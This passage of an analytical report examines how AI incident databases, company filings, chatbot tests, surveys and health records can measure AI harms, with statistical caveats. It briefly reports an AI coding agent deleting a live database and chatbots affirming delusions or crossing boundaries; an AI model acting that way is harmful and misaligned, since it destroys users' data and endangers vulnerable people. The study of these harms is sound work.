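The Replit entry has the opposite and much less serious fault of being too cautious. Its title still includes "Reportedly", although the guide allows editors to state an event directly once the company has admitted it.

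The drone story seems to have no entry in either the AI Incident Database or the OECD's monitor, so there was nothing to correct. If the monitor had picked it up, the software would have added new articles to the entry for four days, and the withdrawal would probably have come within that time. The Apple Card finding came 16 months after the complaint, so articles about it would have created a separate entry and left the original accusation unchanged.

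### Why these cases give no error rate

Two of these four reports were essentially right, one was withdrawn, and one did not hold up on its main point. These four cases don't show how reliable informal reports are in general, because most reports are never confirmed or refuted, and the ones that are aren't typical.

Let t be the share of all reports that are true, s₁ the chance that someone settles a true report, and s₀ the chance that someone settles a false one. The share of settled reports that turn out to be true is

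t × s₁ / (t × s₁ + (1 − t) × s₀)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 reports are true, and outsiders settle 2% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. They would confirm 18 reports and refute 20. Of the settled reports, 47% would be true, compared with 90% of all reports.

The error could also go the other way. Fact-checkers prefer to check claims that already look doubtful, which raises s₀. But a company can confirm a true report by apologizing, and a false story about a private conversation may be impossible to disprove, which lowers s₀. Nobody has measured either chance, so the direction of the error is unknown.

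## How risk assessments use and correct this evidence

Risk assessors still use incident records, often because they have nothing better. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed people who work on AI risk in government safety institutes, companies, universities and civil society. The interviewees consistently wanted to know which harms were becoming more frequent or severe, but incident counts alone are not enough to determine this. The records also have uses that do not require a count of all harms, such as checking what companies tell investors or writing tests for chatbots.

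### Comparing incidents with company filings

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* compares these disclosures with recorded harms. It uses 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies and 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, dated from January 2016 to September 2026. Language models sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the 24 types of the MIT AI Risk Repository. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filings from both before and after the event.

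| When did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and at the next filing | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only at the next filing | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before the incident | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Disclosure depended heavily on the kind of harm. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false chatbot answers, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as political disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about "harmful content". That month, changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and no Alphabet filing covered that type of risk. The researchers suggest that companies disclose harms that someone can make them pay for, but they could not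 test this because they had no data on what the incidents cost.

The researchers counted an incident as covered even if the filing mentioned the risk only in general terms. When a language model reread 94 covered incidents, it found a passage describing the same kind of harm as the incident for 89 of them, but 43 of those passages were about the company's AI as a whole or another system. A stricter test would therefore count more than half of the incidents as undisclosed. A looser test that accepted any warning about AI harm would still count 26% as undisclosed.

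Companies' own incidents seem to have had little influence on their filings. Companies began disclosing a new type of risk 972 times, and only 6% of these disclosures followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous year. Nearly all 972 came after the release of ChatGPT. In their filings, the companies reported just 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

The databases' biases carry over into the study. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, and the study excluded 6,771 of the original 9,001 incidents because no company involved was registered with the SEC. The overall undisclosed share of 50% also depends on the mix of harms in the record. If the databases contain only a third as many harms to society as they should, relative to other harms, a corrected count would include 507 such incidents instead of 169, and at the same disclosure rates the undisclosed share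 would rise to 57%. The contrast between 67% and 2% would remain, because each figure describes only one kind of harm. Comparing kinds of harm is therefore a safer use of the databases than calculating totals, though famous companies are still overrepresented.

### Comparing incidents with what experts expected

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used the AIID to look for risks that experts had neglected. They started with model cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers use these documents to describe a model and its limitations. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections were unfilled templates. In the rest, the researchers found 2,863 distinct risks.

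For the comparison, they used all 37,401 of the developers' risk mentions, including duplicates, along with 967 risks from published frameworks and 869 AIID incidents.

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' frameworks | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
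| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the incidents. Bias and technical limitations together accounted for 81% of developers' mentions. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook fraud and manipulation.

The evidence is stronger for developers than for researchers. A framework normally lists fraud once or a few times, however common it is, while a database adds an entry for every scam that someone submits. The 17% therefore shows how finely the frameworks divide malicious use, but is weak evidence of how seriously researchers take it. The developers' percentages have a different problem, because they include every copy of text that many developers took from one card.

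Rao and colleagues also explain the mismatches in two different ways. They point out that slow harms rarely make the news when researchers list more socioeconomic harm than the database contains, but they fault the experts for listing less fraud than it contains. Both explanations may be right, but news coverage could account for some of the fraud gap too. In the data for *Whose Risks Count?*, malicious use made up 43% of incidents, about twice the share that Rao and colleagues found. *Whose Risks Count?* covered more databases and a later period, so at least one of the two figures is a poor guide to the share among all harms.

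The tool *RiskRAG* (2025) helps developers write the risk section of a model card by retrieving examples from other cards and from the AIID. These examples could remind someone releasing an image generator about deepfake scams, but the tool is unlikely to help with a harm that neither source contains.

### Turning press cases into chatbot tests

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, built a test from 18 reported cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 summarised what the chatbot had done in each case and what had followed. It then wrote five variations for each of 24 demographic groups, which gave

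18 × 24 × 5 = 2,160 scenarios

The researchers ran every scenario on four models, with simulated users whose symptoms worsened in clinically recognised stages. This produced 8,640 conversations and 157,054 chatbot responses. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, graded responses and classified 37% of them as making harm more likely.

This approach can tolerate errors in the press reports. If a newspaper misquoted a chatbot, researchers can still test whether other chatbots would write something similar. They also know how many responses they tested, so they can calculate a failure rate, which they can't do from a collection of news stories.

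The 37% applies only to these scenarios, though. The researchers picked the six conditions because documented cases existed, so homicide has as many scenarios as depression. Because they generated the users' messages in advance, a simulated user gets worse however well the chatbot responds. GPT-5-mini judged each response without seeing the earlier conversation, although the researchers argue that harm builds up over many messages. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* also argues for assessing whole conversations. One of its examples is a widely reported 2023 session in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot crossed boundaries only late in the exchange.

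### Yearly counts in policy reports

Stanford HAI's widely read *AI Index Report 2026* cited the AIID's yearly count as evidence that documented incidents "continued to rise", from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. United Nations University repeated the figures under a heading about trust in AI and called the rise sharp. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* added that the OECD's monthly count, which had reached 435 in early 2026, showed a similar pattern.

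The second count only weakly confirms the first, because both databases rely heavily on news coverage. Neither count is adjusted for growth in exposure, although Help Net Security mentions that wider deployment brings more cases into the record.

Yearly counts also depend on how a database dates its entries and when someone counts them. AIID editors did not add the Zoox turn of August 2025 until June 2026, so any total for 2025 compiled before then leaves it out. *Whose Risks Count?* compared the date in the database with the date the harm began, for incidents where both were known. The database date was a median of 117 days later, and for a quarter of these incidents the gap was about 16 months or more. Switching from one date to the other would move many incidents into a different year.

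### The case for informal evidence and the case against it

Supporters of informal evidence can point out that those with better information have little reason to publish it. Allaham and colleagues argue that journalists, unlike companies' own research teams, are structurally independent and can uncover harms that conflict with corporate goals.

Informal evidence also tends to come early. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024. A year later, psychiatrists reviewing chatbot harms for Psychiatric Times (2025) knew of no systematic monitoring or research on them. In June 2026, Shah and Morrin (2026) wrote in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* that the phenomenon had still appeared mainly in the news media. An assessor who waited for a representative sample would have missed the first warnings. Informal sources can also reveal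 harms that experts left out, such as the grief of Reddit users whose AI companions had changed or disappeared.

Critics can reply that collecting more of the same evidence will not remove its biases. A news-based database with 100,000 entries would still favour harms with identifiable victims and famous companies. The bias can also reinforce itself. A vivid harm gets a category in the databases, then a test, a lawsuit and perhaps a law, each of which brings more attention and more records, while a less vivid harm such as biased credit scoring may get none of these. Developers who use tests built from press cases to improve their chatbots may neglect failures that the press never found.

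A count can also give readers false confidence that they usually wouldn't have without any data. A figure like 362 incidents looks like a measurement of how often AI causes harm, and readers may treat a 55% rise in the count as a rise in danger.

### Existence, cause, frequency and priority

The two sides often answer different questions. The supporters' case is strongest on whether a harm exists at all. One preserved chatbot log can prove that a safeguard failed, even if the user was unusual or a newspaper chose the story because it was shocking.

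Some harms are easier to attribute to AI than others. When Replit's agent deleted a database, the connection was direct and the company confirmed it. Psychological harm is much harder to attribute. Shah and Morrin had excerpts in which a chatbot affirmed a patient's delusions and contradicted medical advice, but the man's mania was substance-induced, so he might have become just as ill without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that such cases can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do.

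The critics are right about frequency, since informal reports can at best set a minimum.

The disagreement matters most when setting priorities, because priorities depend on the other three questions as well as on severity, the cost of a remedy and people's values. One credible report may be enough to justify an inexpensive safeguard, such as stopping a coding agent from deleting a live database without confirmation. But suppose a regulator has ten inspectors and must choose between inspecting chatbot companies and lenders. It needs at least a rough idea of how many people each group harms, and it could easily choose the wrong group if it relied on the number of news stories.

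### How drug safety follows up reports

Medicines regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. They treat reports of suspected side effects as signals and use other studies to find out whether the drug is responsible.

In 1999, for example, a US register received 15 reports of intussusception, a blockage of the bowel, in infants who had been given a new rotavirus vaccine. Some infants develop the condition anyway, so the reports could not show that the vaccine had caused it. In July, health officials responded to the reports by recommending that the vaccine be suspended while they investigated. Murphy and colleagues later provided evidence on cause and frequency in *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (2001), which compared 429 infants who had the condition with 1,763 who did not. The risk was about 22 times as high 3 to 14 days after the first dose, and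 they estimated one extra case for roughly every 5,000 to 10,000 infants vaccinated.

Researchers could do something similar for chatbots by comparing people who have had a first psychotic episode with similar people who have not. They would need to know when each person's chatbot use began or increased, because someone who is becoming ill may start using a chatbot more. They could look for this in users' account histories, just as they can find the date of each dose in vaccination records.

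Even established registers miss most drug side effects. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises Hazell and Shakir's review of 37 studies from 12 countries, which found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Half of the estimates fell between 82% and 98%. If 82% of cases are missing, the true total is about 5.6 times the number of reports, but if 98% are missing, it is 50 times. An analyst therefore cannot correct a count with one standard multiplier, even for drugs.

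Severe cases can go unreported too. Doctors in Canada saw 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, but the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. This is a reason not to assume that databases have captured nearly all deaths connected with chatbots.

Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, show how to measure under-reporting for a particular product. They compared ordinary side-effect reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the side effects that researchers found per 10,000 doses when they actively followed patients. Put simply,

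share reported ≈ (reports per dose sold) / (side effects per dose in the follow-up study)

All five researchers worked for a drug company. The same calculation for a chatbot would require a group of users whom researchers follow closely and the total number of users or conversations. Chatbot companies are in the best position to do such a study, and outsiders would need the companies' usage figures.

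### Estimating the cases that no list contains

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate a total from overlapping lists. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking those they catch, releasing them and checking how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. For two lists of incidents, the simplest formula is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where N is now the estimated total number of cases, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of cases on both. If one list has 100 cases, the other has 60 and they share 30, the estimate is 100 × 60 / 30 = 200. The first list contains half of the cases on the second, so it presumably contains half of all cases. Together the lists contain 130 different cases, which leaves an estimated 70 on neither.

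The method assumes that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases violate this assumption because they draw on much of the same news. The AIAAIC collection is also one of the largest sources of submissions to the AIID.

Suppose 400 cases occurred, of which 100 made national news. The first database includes 80% of the publicised cases and the second includes 60%. Each includes 10% of the other 300.

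| | All cases | First database | Second database | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicised | 100 | 80 | 60 | 48 | 100 |
| Not publicised | 300 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 300 |
| Analysed together | 400 | 110 | 90 | 51 | 194 |

An analyst who combined all the cases would estimate 194, less than half the true number, because the publicised cases inflate the overlap between the lists. Analysing publicised and unpublicised cases separately gives the correct total of 400. In practice, nobody knows exactly which features make a case likely to appear on both lists, so some of the error usually remains. The estimate for unpublicised cases also depends on only three matches.

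Analysts can also overestimate the total if they fail to recognise the same case on both lists. If they missed 10 of the 30 shared cases in the first example, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300. This would be a serious problem with the Human Line accounts, which contain no identifying details.

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a more elaborate version of the method to estimate unrecorded deaths at sea. It uses data on which reporting systems recorded each incident and how many people died to estimate the missing incidents and deaths within separate groups. AI incidents would need similar treatment, since one entry may concern a single victim and another thousands. But no version of the method can estimate harms that have no chance of being recorded on any list, such as loan refusals that nobody connects with a model.

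### What surveys can add

Surveys reach people who would never complain publicly, but the results depend on whom researchers ask. Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026) describes an American Psychological Association survey of 1,242 licensed US psychologists, conducted in April 2026. Three in four said patients had talked about using AI, and 97% believed that chatbots could unintentionally reinforce negative behaviour. The 97% figure measures concern about what could happen, not how many psychologists had seen it happen.

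The three in four refers to psychologists, and the share of patients could be far lower. If each psychologist saw 40 patients and 3.4% of patients mentioned AI, the chance that a psychologist heard about it from at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.034)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.75

*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that surveys of the public and of chatbot users in Germany, Britain and the United States suggest roughly 25% to 50% of respondents use chatbots for mental health, but that comparable estimates for people receiving psychiatric or psychological care are largely absent. These figures help estimate how many people are exposed, but surveys are much worse at measuring rare harms. If one person in 1,000 has suffered a serious harm and 1% of the others report one by mistake, a survey of 10,000 people would record about 10 real cases and 100 false ones.

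### What health records can add

Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, argues that healthcare providers' data are probably the best way to get representative figures on chatbot harm. His main example is a Danish study of psychiatric records from September 2022 to June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, then read the 181 notes they found, which were about 126 patients. Chatbot use appeared to have harmed 38 of the patients, most often by worsening their delusions. Another 32 seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

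The researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Reiter describes the records as covering 1.5 million people, which is roughly the population of the region the psychiatric service covers. The share is about 0.07% of the patients screened, but it would be 0.0025%, or 28 times lower, with Reiter's figure.

The Danish figure is also about five times the 0.013% that Bergson and colleagues found at Vanderbilt, but the Vanderbilt figure covers only worsened psychosis, while the Danish one includes suicidal behaviour, eating disorders and other problems. Delusions were the main problem in 11 of the Danish cases, or 0.02% of patients, which is much closer to the Vanderbilt result.

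Like the Vanderbilt study, the Danish one could find only cases that clinicians had written down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the Danish research group, calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". Harmful cases became more common in the notes over time, and he attributes part of the increase to staff knowing more about the technology. Trends in health records can therefore reflect changes in attention, as trends in the news do. The study also could not establish cause, because nobody knows how the patients would have fared without a chatbot.

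Hamilton Morrin, who led the study of the Human Line accounts, is following it up with a project at South London and Maudsley, a mental health service in London. The project will use anonymised records to examine how often chatbots are mentioned, who uses them and whether their use appears linked to changes in psychotic symptoms.

Researchers need permission to use records like these, and outsiders often can't check the results. In Denmark, privacy law prevented the researchers from sharing their data, and they could not describe individual cases in detail.

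A study that follows users from the start avoids some of these problems. Reiter describes one in which 100 patients used a medical chatbot to prepare for an appointment while doctors watched. The doctors never needed to stop a session, though in three cases they added safety information or corrected minor errors. With a sample of 100, the true rate of sessions that need stopping could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. People using a chatbot alone at night may also behave differently from patients under a doctor's supervision.

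### Who controls the usage data

AI companies have data that outsiders lack, including the number of conversations and what users wrote, but so far they have published very little of it. The few percentages OpenAI has released are easy to misuse. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But their figure is a share of Vanderbilt patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users in one week and of messages, so the similarity does not support either estimate.

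OpenAI's percentages also count signs of distress, which users may have had before they opened the chatbot. The company could test whether the chatbot made things better or worse by giving an updated model to one randomly chosen group, leaving another on the old version and comparing the results. If 0.15% of users normally showed signs of suicidal planning in a week and the update cut that by a tenth, the company would need about a million users in each group to detect the difference reliably.

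OpenAI has enough users to do this, but no hospital or university does. Outside researchers would need the company's cooperation and might have to accept its terms, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack did.
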